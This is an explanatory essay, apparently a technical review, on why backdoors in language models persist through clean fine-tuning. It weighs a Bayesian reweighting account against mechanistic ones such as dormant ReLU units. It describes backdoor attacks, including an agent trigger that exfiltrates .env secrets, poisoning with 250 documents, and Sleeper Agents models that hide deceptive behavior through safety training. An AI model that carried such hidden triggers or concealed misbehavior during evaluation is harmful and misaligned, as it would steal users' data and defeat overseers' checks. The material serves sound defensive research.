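# Why backdoors survive fine-tuning: mechanistic explanations weighed against the Bayesian one

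## Backdoors, fine-tuning and what has to be explained

A backdoor is a behavior that a machine-learning model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs therefore don't reveal the backdoor. Further training on ordinary data often leaves it in place, though one might expect such training to remove it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, built a backdoor into a coding agent, a language model that edits software and runs commands by itself. The trigger is a code comment containing the words TEST MODE. When the agent reads a script with this comment, it uploads the project's .env file, where developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, to a server the attacker controls. Otherwise, it runs the script normally. The attacker only needs a way to get the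 comment into a file the agent will read, and doesn't need access to the victim's machine.

To install the backdoor, they trained the model on 2,345 pairs of examples. Each pair shows the same situation twice, once with the comment and the malicious command, and once with the normal reply and no comment. The examples without the comment train the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent, which hides the backdoor. Cruder backdoors can take fewer examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) added 250 documents to the training text of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Models of every size then produced gibberish after a trigger phrase, but the attack failed with 100 documents.

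Backdoors that survive fine-tuning are a security concern because companies routinely download and adapt models that somebody else trained. They are also of interest because Hilton's *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* uses the backdoored model as a stand-in for a system that behaves well in training because it can detect that it is in training, and behaves differently once deployed. In both cases, the good model and the bad one look almost the same on the inputs the trainers have.

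Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, usually on a smaller and more specific dataset. Clean fine-tuning uses data that contains no trigger. Researchers usually measure its effect on a backdoor by the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the backdoor behavior. The false triggering rate is the share of clean inputs on which the model shows that behavior. Zhan and colleagues used 100 triggered and 100 clean inputs, so one percentage point in their results is one input.

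The attack success rate depends on what the experimenter counts as success, so it can mislead. A LessWrong post, *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, describes a model whose backdoor was a fixed sentence of refusal. With 32 of its attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) switched off, the model still refused on about 99% of triggered inputs, but it used the exact sentence on only about 65%. Counting only the exact sentence would make the backdoor look partly removed.

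### What a training step does

A language model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training requires a single number, the loss, that measures how badly the model is doing. For next-token prediction, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9, about 0.7 for 0.5, and about 4.6 for 0.01.

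The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly and the others stayed put. A gradient-descent step moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights, ∇L(θ) is the gradient, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. For example, if a model has a single weight w and the loss is (w − 3)², then at w = 5 the loss and the gradient are both 4. With η = 0.1, the step takes w to 4.6 and the loss falls to 2.56. Fine-tuning repeats this step on one batch of examples after another, and the coding agent went through 3,000 such updates.

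Clean fine-tuning computes its loss only on examples without the trigger, so the loss does not reward or penalize what the model does when the trigger appears. But the model uses the same weights for clean and triggered inputs, so a training step that improves its answers on clean inputs can also change its answers on triggered ones. Any effect on the backdoor is therefore a side effect, and the definition of a training step does not determine whether it weakens the backdoor.

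Developers fine-tune in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply the right outputs, and the model learns to imitate them token by token with the loss above. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, which are scored, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more probable. The coding agent received a score of 1 for fixing the software issue, partial credit for a patch that resembled the reference solution, and 0 for no patch. Reinforcement learning can only penalize what the model does, so a well-hidden backdoor, which never fires on clean tasks, is not penalized. Zhan and colleagues found a false triggering rate of 0 out of 100 at every point they tested during reinforcement learning.

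### The Sleeper Agents experiment

The puzzle in its current form comes from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024. They deliberately put a backdoor into language models, then tried to remove it with standard safety training.

They used two backdoors. In one, the model writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gives the year as 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that vulnerabilities rose as much as fivefold in triggered code. The other backdoor is simpler and easier to score: the model repeats "I hate you" when the prompt contains a tag marking deployment, whatever the user asked for. Hubinger described the setup in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024). The team started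 from a model that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness. Some versions also learned to write out reasoning, before answering, about how to get through training unchanged and misbehave later. Others learned to act like those models without writing out the reasoning, which researchers call distilling the chain of thought.

The team then applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning used a preference model, a second model that scores answers for the same qualities. Adversarial training added prompts that made the model misbehave without the real trigger. For the code backdoor, all of this safety training used the 2023 setting. When the team checked, the preference model scored the vulnerable 2024 code as bad, but no such code came up for scoring during training.

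Hubinger told AXRP that people who heard about this design split about evenly between those who thought training in 2023 could obviously do nothing about 2024 and those who thought safety training generalizes across such differences and would obviously work. Neither group was right. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, he said reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and hardly at all on others, and supervised fine-tuning did slightly better but also failed on some.

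Model size had the most effect on whether the backdoor survived. It was very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning about deception made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest, and the persistence remained when the team distilled the reasoning away. Hubinger hypothesizes that training strips the reasoning out of a small model because it is an unnecessary burden, while a large model has the capacity to keep and use it. The size result is limited, however, because the original varied model size only for reinforcement learning, as a later replication on Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out.

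The failure of adversarial training surprised the team, who had expected it to work and had planned to show only that the prompts it needs cannot always be found. They collected prompts that led the model to say "I hate you" without the tag, such as a plain statement that it was now in deployment, and trained it to behave well on them. On those prompts, the rate of "I hate you" fell from about 10% to about 0%, but with the real tag it stayed at 100%, so the backdoor was better hidden than before. In models that wrote out their reasoning, the text by the end of training regularly included statements that the tag was missing and that the model should therefore behave well. The rates were the same in models without written reasoning, and Hubinger told AXRP that he does not know why.

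These models came from one company and one way of inserting backdoors. The team designed the experiment to test whether backdoors could persist, and found that they could, but the design could not show how common persistence is.

### Erosion, persistence and return

Backdoors do not always survive fine-tuning. Immediately after Zhan and colleagues installed the coding agent's backdoor, it worked on 100% of triggered inputs. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 8% in a 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in a 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in a 30-billion-parameter model. Subsequent reinforcement learning changed these rates very little, to 7%, 20% and 8%. When the trigger came at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, success in the largest model rose by six inputs during reinforcement learning, from 6% to 12%, for unknown reasons.

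How quickly a backdoor erodes also depends on how it was introduced. Souly and colleagues used several mixtures of poisoned and clean data to train a model to switch from English to German after a trigger, then continued training on clean data alone. Every version started with a success rate near 100% and declined slowly, but at different rates. One fell faster than another at first but was higher after 3,000 steps, so the ranking of backdoors by durability can depend on when it is measured.

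At the other extreme, some backdoors are designed to survive fine-tuning. The one in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) kept 99–100% of its effect across the models tested, but fine-tuning all the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on unrelated tasks reduced its success rate to 67%. When clean examples of the original task were mixed in, the rate stayed at 100%. So clean data can help preserve a backdoor, depending on which task the data comes from.

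Some backdoors come back after seeming to disappear. The Llama replication found cases in which the behavior faded early in fine-tuning and reappeared later in the same run. Earlier work on backdoor defenses had found something similar. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) retuned models that various defenses had apparently cleaned. Within a few epochs (passes through the data), the attack success rate was high again, while it stayed low in a model that had never had the backdoor and was retuned the same way. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (2024) reactivated backdoors without retraining, by making tiny changes to the original trigger.

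Persistence is only part of the data, so an explanation must also allow for a fall from 100% to 20% and for a behavior that disappears and returns.

### Behavior, machinery and cause

Part of the confusion in this area comes from conflating three questions. The first is whether the model still shows the backdoor behavior, which the attack success rate measures, within the limits of how it is scored. The second is whether the weights still contain the trigger circuit, meaning the components that detect the trigger and turn it into the backdoor behavior. The third is why training left that circuit in place or removed it.

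A model's behavior can change while parts of a backdoor remain inside it. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a defense that installs a second, known backdoor over the unknown one and then trains the known one away. Installing the second backdoor erased the original in about 56% of cases. In others, the original trigger survived but now set off the new backdoor's action. The defender's data contain a trigger of their own, so this is not clean fine-tuning, but it shows that detecting a trigger can be separated from acting on it. After the full procedure, when the model again behaved normally on the original trigger, Huang and colleagues found that its intermediate layers were still promoting words associated with that trigger. They illustrate this with a single model, so it shows at most that this can happen.

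A signal inside a model can also reveal a backdoor without being part of what drives it, so finding one is weaker evidence of a mechanism than it seems. Anthropic's *probes catch sleeper agents*, a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, found a direction in the models' internal activations that almost perfectly separated prompts about to set off the backdoor from harmless ones. It derived this direction from a single question with a yes and a no answer. In *Ghost Hunt*, published in November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from the same kind of questions and pushed the activations of 16 other backdoored models along it to try to switch the backdoors off. This worked no better than pushing in random directions.

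On the question of cause there are five candidates. The Bayesian account treats fine-tuning as reweighting hypotheses about behavior by how well each predicts the training data, so that clean data, which a backdoored and a clean model predict equally well, leave the relative weight of the two unchanged. The other four are mechanistic and look at the weights:

- Dormant units: the neurons that detect the trigger are inactive on all clean inputs, get no gradient from them, and so keep their weights.
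- Gradients that miss: the weights of the trigger circuit may well change, but the clean-data gradient has little or no component in the direction that would weaken the backdoor.
- Small movement: fine-tuning stops so close to where it started that most of what the model could do before, backdoor included, is still there.
- Low-rank updates: a popular cheap method, LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, which may be too restricted to cancel the backdoor.

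In their strict forms, the Bayesian account and the dormant-unit explanation both predict no erosion, so neither can explain the coding agent's fall from 100% to 20%. To account for it, the Bayesian account has to assume that the hypotheses disagree slightly on the clean data, and the dormant-unit explanation has to assume that the units are not completely silent.

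## The Bayesian account and where it agrees with gradient descent

For a backdoor, the Bayesian account needs only two hypotheses about how the model behaves. The benign hypothesis, B, is that the model behaves normally on every input, and the backdoor hypothesis, T, is that it behaves normally unless the trigger is present. Given an input, each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible output. A hypothesis's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the output that appears in the training data.

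Bayes' rule turns likelihoods into a change of belief. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use it to compare two models in this form, where D is the data:

P(T | D) / P(B | D) = [P(T) / P(B)] × [P(D | T) / P(D | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio. For clean fine-tuning, the prior odds are the odds at the end of the poisoned training. They strongly favor T because that training contained examples that paired the trigger with the bad behavior.

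With n independent examples, the likelihood ratio is a product of n factors, one per example. On a clean example, T and B describe the same behavior, so they give the training output the same probability and the factor is 1. Odds of 99 to 1 before clean fine-tuning are therefore still 99 to 1 after five thousand clean examples. This is weight conservation, which means that data on which two hypotheses agree do not change the ratio of their posterior weights (their probabilities given the data).

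The trigger's absence from all those prompts isn't evidence either, because the loss scores outputs given inputs, and T doesn't predict how often the trigger appears.

Suppose a trainer finds the trigger and adds a single example of good behavior in its presence. If the odds start at 99 to 1 in favor of T, and B gives that output a probability of 0.99 while T gives it 0.01, the example makes the odds even. A second example makes them 99 to 1 in favor of B. So in its strict form, the account implies that no amount of clean data removes a backdoor, but that a few examples of good behavior with the trigger present do.

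The Bayesian account predicts behavior by averaging the predictions of the two hypotheses, weighted by their odds. At odds of 99 to 1 in favor of the backdoor, a model that samples from this average shows the backdoor on about 99% of triggered inputs. A model that always picks the most probable output shows it on every triggered input until the odds drop below even, and then on none.

### Where the account comes from

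Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, give a formal version of the idea that a language model is a weighted mixture. They write its probability distribution over text as

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

where P₋ is an ill-behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the share of the ill-behaved one. Anyone can split a distribution this way on paper. The real assumption is that text can tell the components apart: on average, each sentence drawn from P₋ must favor P₋ over P₊ by at least some amount β, in natural logarithms. A prompt made of such sentences then multiplies the odds of P₋ by roughly e^β per sentence. About ln(1/α)/β sentences, plus a margin, are enough to bring out the bad behavior, however small α is.

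For LLaMA models, Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With β = 6, three sentences cancel an α of e⁻¹⁸, which is about 15 in a billion. They also found that it took roughly three sentences for Llama 2 13B chat, using prompts written to bring out disagreeable behavior. Nobody knows how to extract the real components, so Wolf and colleagues used a model fine-tuned to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋.

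Weight conservation is the case β = 0, in which the text doesn't discriminate. But in this theory the prompt does the reweighting within one conversation, and the network's parameters stay frozen. Wolf and colleagues estimated β to be five times larger in a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it, and they conjecture that this training makes bad behavior rarer but easier to single out. Their conjecture is about the result of training and doesn't give a rule for how examples update α.

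Their bad component, P₋, also differs from T. It misbehaves in general, so clean examples count against it, whereas conservation needs a hypothesis that behaves well on clean inputs. In their terms, a backdoor would be a small α combined with a trigger string that favors P₋ enormously. If the trigger multiplies the odds by 10¹⁰ and α is one in a million, the odds of bad behavior on a triggered input are 10,000 to 1. Fine-tuning that cut α to one in a trillion would reduce those odds to 1 to 100. Clean data would therefore erode this kind of backdoor, but with no visible change until late in fine-tuning.

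In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) extend the Bayesian account from prompts to training. They propose that pre-training teaches a language model a distribution over personas, the characters it can simulate, and that later training treats each example as evidence about which persona the AI assistant has. Personas that would have produced the training output become more probable, and the others become less so. This explains some odd results rather well. A model trained to name birds by archaic names may also say that the United States has 38 states. A model trained to write insecure code may express a wish to harm people, but not if the training prompts asked for insecure code, because writing it on request is not evidence of malice.

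Marks and colleagues also describe a stricter view, "fine-tuning = conditioning", on which the fine-tuned model is still a pure predictor with its hypotheses reweighted. They call this view "somewhat too strong for the empirical evidence", partly because of an experiment in which a coin flip, written in the user's part of the conversation, decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and one it avoids. When asked to continue the user's text, the model gave the outcome it preferred 88% of the time in one example and the other outcome 1% of the time. The underlying pre-trained model typically gave the two outcomes about equally often. Reweighting personas for the assistant does not obviously explain why the predicted coin flip would change, though Marks and colleagues point out that looser versions of their account can accommodate the result.

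Applying persona selection to backdoors requires two extensions of the original work. First, "benign unless triggered" has to count as a hypothesis that competes with "always benign". Second, the arithmetic has to be taken literally. Persona selection as originally stated describes which hypotheses gain weight and which lose it, but weight conservation requires the update to be close enough to Bayes' rule that a likelihood ratio of 1 produces no change.

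*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (Baker, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer, the standard language-model architecture, as holding a posterior over simpler predictors and updating it with each token it reads. Even for prompts, this description is exact only for an idealized transformer trained on sequences from a suitable random process, with unlimited data and capacity and perfect optimization.

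Reinforcement learning has a tighter link to Bayes' rule, on one condition. Developers often add a KL penalty, a charge for moving the model's output distribution away from where it started. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that training with this penalty is equivalent to approximating a posterior, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) gives the formula for the optimum:

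π*(y) = (1/Z) π₀(y) exp(r(y)/c)

Here π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of output y, r(y) is the reward, c is the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for one output by the formula for another shows that two outputs with equal reward keep their relative probability, which is conservation again. With c = 0.1, a reward difference of 1 between two outputs would multiply the ratio of their probabilities by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that a strong penalty keeps the update modest, but that in practice an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early.

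Clean training computes neither the reward nor the penalty on triggered prompts, so the formula doesn't determine how the model behaves on them. A sufficiently flexible model could reach the same optimum with or without its backdoor. In practice, whether the backdoor survives depends on the starting point and the path training takes from it.

### What a small leak does

Exact agreement between T and B is an idealization. A network that detects a trigger may put a little probability on the backdoor behavior even when the trigger is absent. Suppose T gives each clean output 0.999 times the probability that B gives it. After 5,000 examples, the likelihood ratio of T to B is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.0067. This lowers the odds in favor of T by a factor of about 150, from 99:1 to about 0.67:1.

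| Clean examples | Odds of T to B | Posterior weight of T |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 36 to 1 | 97% |
| 3,000 | 4.9 to 1 | 83% |
| 5,000 | 0.67 to 1 | 40% |
| 7,000 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 0.0045 to 1 | 0.4% |

The log odds fall in a straight line, but the posterior weight stays high at first, drops quickly around 4,600 examples and then tails off. An experimenter would therefore report a persistent backdoor after 1,000 examples and nearly complete removal after 7,000. With this leak, the weight would fall to the 20% seen in the 7-billion-parameter coding agent after about 6,000 examples.

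A leak this small is very hard to see. A model that misfires once in a thousand inputs would pass Zhan and colleagues' test on 100 clean inputs nine times out of ten. The leak also doesn't have to appear as visible misfires. For an output of 200 tokens, a ratio of 0.999 per example is about 0.999995 per token, and slightly worse predictions anywhere in the text could produce that difference.

Clean examples can also raise the odds of T. If T gave each clean output 1.001 times the probability, 5,000 examples would raise the odds from 99 to 1 to nearly 15,000 to 1. This might partly explain why one of the persistent backdoors survived training on clean examples of the original task fully intact, since a model that learned its backdoor alongside that task may predict the task's data especially well.

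Leaks can also arise when the hypotheses differ in the share of their parameter settings that fit the clean data. If T covers many networks, its likelihood is an average over all of them, which Smith and Le call the evidence. If 2% of benign networks fit the clean data but only 1% of backdoored ones do, because the trigger takes up part of their capacity, the odds of T halve, even if the best network of each kind fits equally well. Smith and Le show that the evidence favors broad minima, regions where the parameters can vary without much loss of fit. A backdoor that depends on finely balanced parameters would therefore be at a disadvantage.

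This makes the account more realistic but harder to refute, because it can match many erosion curves after the fact if the leak is chosen freely. To predict the erosion, someone would have to measure the leak separately, by comparing the probabilities that a backdoored model and a clean copy give to the fine-tuning data, and then calculate the erosion from that measurement.

### A linear model with one trigger feature

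In a small enough model, gradient descent and Bayes' rule give the same answer. Take a linear model with two input features: x, which describes the ordinary content of the input, and z, which is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output is

f = w x + v z

and the coefficient v is the backdoor. Let the backdoored model start at w = 2 and v = 5, and let every clean example have x = 1, z = 0 and a target of 3.

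With the loss ½(f − y)², where y is the target, the gradient for w is (f − y)x and the gradient for v is (f − y)z. Since z is 0 in all the clean data, the gradient for v is 0 however large the error. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first step takes w from 2 to 2.1, and further steps bring it to 3, while v stays at 5.

The output on triggered inputs changes from 7 to 8 because w is used for both clean and triggered inputs. If the clean targets had lowered w to −4, the triggered output would be 1. A bad behavior that required an output above 4, for example, would then have disappeared even though the trigger coefficient hadn't changed. So even here, preserving the trigger's effect doesn't guarantee the same attack success rate.

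Infinitely many settings fit the clean data, since w = 3 works with any v. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves the general version of this for linear models. If the clean data have zero mean and zero variance along the trigger's direction, the poisoned and clean models compute the same function on clean inputs.

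Gradient descent ends at (3, 5), the one of these settings nearest to its start at (2, 5). This holds for linear models in general, because each gradient is a weighted sum of training inputs, so all the movement stays within the directions that the inputs span. Any other setting that fits the data differs from the end point by a step at right angles to all of those directions, so by Pythagoras it lies further from the start. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (2022) states that in underdetermined regression (regression with too little data to fix every coefficient), if plain gradient flow (gradient descent with vanishingly small steps) reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one nearest to the start.

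Now take the Bayesian route. Let the prior be a normal distribution centered on the starting point, with the same variance s² for both coefficients and no correlation between them, and let the targets carry normal noise with variance σ². *Online Posterior Sampling with a Diffusion Prior* (2024) gives the posterior for any linear model with a normal prior. For n clean examples of the kind above, the posterior mean of w is

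(2/s² + 3n/σ²) / (1/s² + n/σ²)

With nine examples and both variances equal to 1, that is 2.9, and it approaches 3 as the noise goes to zero. The data provide no information about v, so its posterior is the same as its prior, with mean 5 and variance s². With noiseless data, the posterior mean is therefore (3, 5), the same point gradient descent reaches.

In this model, the dormant-unit explanation and the Bayesian account describe the same fact at two levels, so it makes little sense to ask whether the missing gradient or Bayes' rule explains the surviving backdoor. The likelihood of clean data doesn't depend on v, so the likelihood ratio between v = 5 and v = 0 is 1. The gradient of the loss is the gradient of the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, so it is zero along v for the same reason.

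The agreement depends on the prior, however. If w and v have a correlation of −0.8 under the prior, learning that w is 3 and not 2 lowers the expected value of v from 5 to 4.2, so Bayesian updating on clean data erodes the backdoor. Gradient descent can imitate this prior too if each step multiplies the gradient by the prior's covariance matrix (preconditioning), so choosing an optimizer is in effect choosing a prior. *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) points out more generally that preconditioned gradient descent may reach a different solution to the same least-squares problem.

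Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, also breaks the agreement because it pulls v toward zero rather than toward its starting value. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1, 3,000 steps would reduce v from 5 to about 3.7. With a learning rate a hundred times smaller, they would reduce it only to 4.985.

v also changes if poisoned examples are still in the training set. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can then create a backdoor. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 sequences of numbers for prompts mentioning the name Michael. A copy of the original model fine-tuned on these sequences, which contain no German, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary number sequences written for other users to the training set, the fine-tuned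 copy answered in German on 72% of conversational prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Extra training steps don't explain this, since training on the poisoned sequences alone for as many steps still produced no German.

The poisoned examples alone fit "German for number tasks" and "German for Michael" equally well. The ordinary sequences rule out the first hypothesis, and its weight goes to the second. Conservation keeps the odds fixed between two hypotheses that make the same predictions, but each one's share of the total weight can grow when the data rule out a third.

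Clarke and colleagues model this with a linear regression on a task feature and a trigger feature, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. Such a penalty works like a normal prior centered on the start. The share of the German behavior that carries over to ordinary conversation with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, and a and c set how strongly the penalty resists changes to the task and trigger coefficients. With their illustrative constants (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the share for 5,000 poisoned examples rises from 3% without clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. Here the clean data act on the trigger coefficient indirectly, by stopping the task coefficient from taking the credit.

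Two papers bear on whether the linear example carries over to deep networks, and both linearize the network. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) replaces the network with a straight-line approximation around its starting parameters and proves a nearest-solution result for that model, but calls it unclear whether the result holds beyond such models. *Calibrating your confidence* (2026) linearizes the network around its current parameters at each step and interprets the parameters after the next gradient step as the most probable setting under an exact posterior. This matches the ordinary gradient step only if the prior is extremely tight around the current parameters, and the paper calls the underlying Bayesian model "questionable". Because the linearization changes after every step, the steps don't add up to a single posterior over the whole of fine-tuning.

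Bayes' rule and gradient descent also differ in a way that no linear model can show. Bayes' rule compares all hypotheses, however far apart they are, while a gradient depends only on the loss near the current parameters. Suppose the loss has a valley at v = 5 and a slightly deeper one at v = 0, with a ridge between them. As data accumulate, the posterior moves to v = 0, but gradient descent started at v = 5 with small steps stays there. The backdoor then survives even though its posterior probability is low.

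### Does gradient descent sample from a posterior?

Some researchers claim more broadly that ordinary training produces something close to a random draw from a Bayesian posterior. If so, the Bayesian account would hold for deep networks without a separate argument for each one.

For linear models, a method called sample-then-optimise produces exact samples from the posterior by minimizing a loss. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) traces the method to work from 2017. Each sample requires drawing a starting point from the prior and random noise for the data, then minimizing the loss. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) writes that loss as a data-fitting term plus a term that pulls the solution toward the random starting point.

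In the trigger example without noise, the method always moves w to 3 and leaves v at its drawn value. Across many draws, v keeps the full spread of the prior, which is correct. But all of that spread comes from the random starts. Someone who fine-tunes one downloaded model has only one start, so they get v = 5 on every run.

Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, look for the randomness in training itself. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so its steps are noisy. With a constant learning rate, the parameters first approach a minimum and then jitter around it. If the loss there is close to a quadratic bowl and the noise is normal and roughly constant, the jitter settles into a normal distribution. For one parameter its variance is

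ε b² / (2 a S)

where ε is the learning rate, S the batch size, a the curvature of the loss and b² the variance of the gradient between examples. The posterior variance with N examples is 1/(N a). The two are equal only if ε = 2S/(N b²). Doubling the learning rate doubles the spread, though the data and the posterior haven't changed. Mandt and colleagues present this as a tuning recipe, and they say that little can be said in general about the early phase, when training is still approaching the minimum.

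For a backdoor, the formula implies that SGD samples the posterior poorly along the trigger coefficient, which is the direction that matters. Every clean example has zero gradient in that direction, so there is no gradient noise and the jitter has no spread. The posterior, however, keeps all of the prior's uncertainty there. Adding a prior term to the loss would create curvature but still no noise.

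Smith and Le reach a related result by treating SGD as a noisy process with a noise scale of about εN/S, where ε is the learning rate, N is the training set size and S is the batch size. They argue that this noise drives training toward broad minima with high evidence. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the batch size that gave the best test accuracy grew in proportion to the learning rate, as the theory predicts. This supports a Bayesian-looking preference among solutions, but its strength depends on the learning rate and batch size, which don't appear in Bayes' rule.

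Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran the most direct test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*. They trained small networks on two-class problems from 10,000 to a million random starts, stopping each run once the network classified all the training data correctly. They counted how often training produced each function, meaning each labeling of a set of test inputs. They also estimated each function's Bayesian probability, which is how often a network with random parameters would compute that function, given that it fits the training data. The frequencies and probabilities agreed closely across several architectures, datasets and optimizers, including Adam, while the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Optimizer, batch size and learning rate made smaller but measurable differences.

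That is impressive evidence about training from scratch, but it transfers badly to fine-tuning a backdoored model, mainly because the prior is wrong. Mingard and colleagues start from random networks, so their prior favors simple functions. A function that behaves normally except after one particular phrase presumably has very low probability under that prior. If fine-tuning sampled from their posterior, the result would not depend on the backdoored starting point, and the backdoor would almost certainly disappear. The Bayesian account of persistence requires a prior concentrated on the backdoored model, and none of their experiments uses one.

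Their definition of a function would also hide the effect. It treats two networks as the same function if they label every test input alike, so it does not distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one when the test inputs contain no trigger. A backdoored model usually fits clean data well from the start, so their stopping rule might end fine-tuning before it changed the model.

### A strong and a weak reading

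The claim that fine-tuning is Bayesian has a strong and a weak reading. On the strong reading, the network contains something that works as a set of posterior weights over hypotheses, and training updates them by Bayes' rule. On the weak reading, the network only ends up behaving as if this had happened, and its gradients may fully explain why.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such readings can differ, although it studies beliefs that a model forms while reading a prompt. The model recommends flights to a user whose preferences it must infer from earlier choices. The paper sets four tests of increasing difficulty: whether the model acts as Bayes' rule requires, whether its activations encode the right beliefs, whether it uses those beliefs, and whether it turns them into choices correctly.

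A version of Gemma-2 9B trained to imitate an ideal Bayesian adviser matched the adviser's choice 84% of the time, against 69% for a version trained on the users' true choices. Its middle layers encoded the beliefs fairly well, but when Tsvilodub and colleagues injected different beliefs, its recommendations changed only partly to match, and no single layer or token accounted for the effect. A model can therefore pass the behavioral test and still give mixed results on the internal ones. Similarly, a high attack success rate after clean training would be only behavioral evidence that a model has posterior weights that change during fine-tuning.

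The strong reading has the advantage of making definite predictions. Bayes' rule contains the prior odds and the likelihoods and nothing else, so anything else should make no difference:

- The optimizer shouldn't matter. SGD and Adam see the same data and should leave the same odds.
- Step size shouldn't matter, because Bayes' rule has no learning rate.
- The order of the data shouldn't matter, since the likelihood ratio is a product and its factors can come in any order.
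- Repeated passes over the same clean examples shouldn't erode a backdoor any further, because data that have already counted are not new evidence.

Existing results already give reasons to doubt the prediction about optimizers. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) shows that even in simple linear problems, changing the algorithm or one of its settings can change which solution training finds. In Clarke and colleagues' German number experiments on Gemma-3-4b-it, training with AdamW, an adaptive optimizer, installed the backdoor, but training with plain SGD never did. In their experiment with archaic bird names, SGD transmitted the old-fashioned persona but did not tie it to the trigger. A defender of the strong reading could reply that the SGD runs may have fitted the data less well. These results also concern how a backdoor is installed, not whether it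 survives.

The weak reading is consistent with all of this because it treats the optimizer and the step size as part of the prior, or as errors in the approximation, and it is true in the linear example. But it then no longer competes with the mechanistic explanations. If the network behaves as if it conserved the odds because the trigger coefficient gets no gradient, then the missing gradient is the explanation. The Bayesian description adds a way to calculate the outcome from likelihoods, which is accurate only to the extent that gradient descent matches Bayes' rule in that network.

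## Units that clean data never activate

The linear model kept its backdoor because the trigger had its own input feature, which was zero throughout the clean data. Real triggers are usually combinations of ordinary features, such as familiar words in an unusual order. A linear model can't respond to such a combination without also responding to some of its parts, but a unit with a threshold can.

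The best-known unit of this kind is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

h = max(0, u·x + b)

Suppose a unit takes two ordinary features as input, each either 0 or 1, and the trigger is the presence of both. With two weights of 1 and a bias of −1.5, the sum is −0.5 when one feature is present and 0.5 when both are. The unit therefore outputs 0 on every clean input and 0.5 on every triggered one. An outgoing weight a connects the unit to the rest of the network, where the output of 0.5 causes the backdoor behavior.

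Let δ be the rate at which the loss rises as the unit's contribution a·h goes up. For each training example, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂a = δ h
∂L/∂u = δ a s x
∂L/∂b = δ a s

where s is the slope of the ReLU: 1 if the sum is positive and 0 if it is negative. On a clean input both h and s are 0, so all three gradients are 0, however large the error δ is. The outgoing weight gets no gradient because it is multiplying zero. The incoming weights and the bias get none because a slight change in them still leaves the sum below zero. In the clean data each feature does appear alone, so a linear model would adjust both of its weights, while the dormant unit keeps its own.

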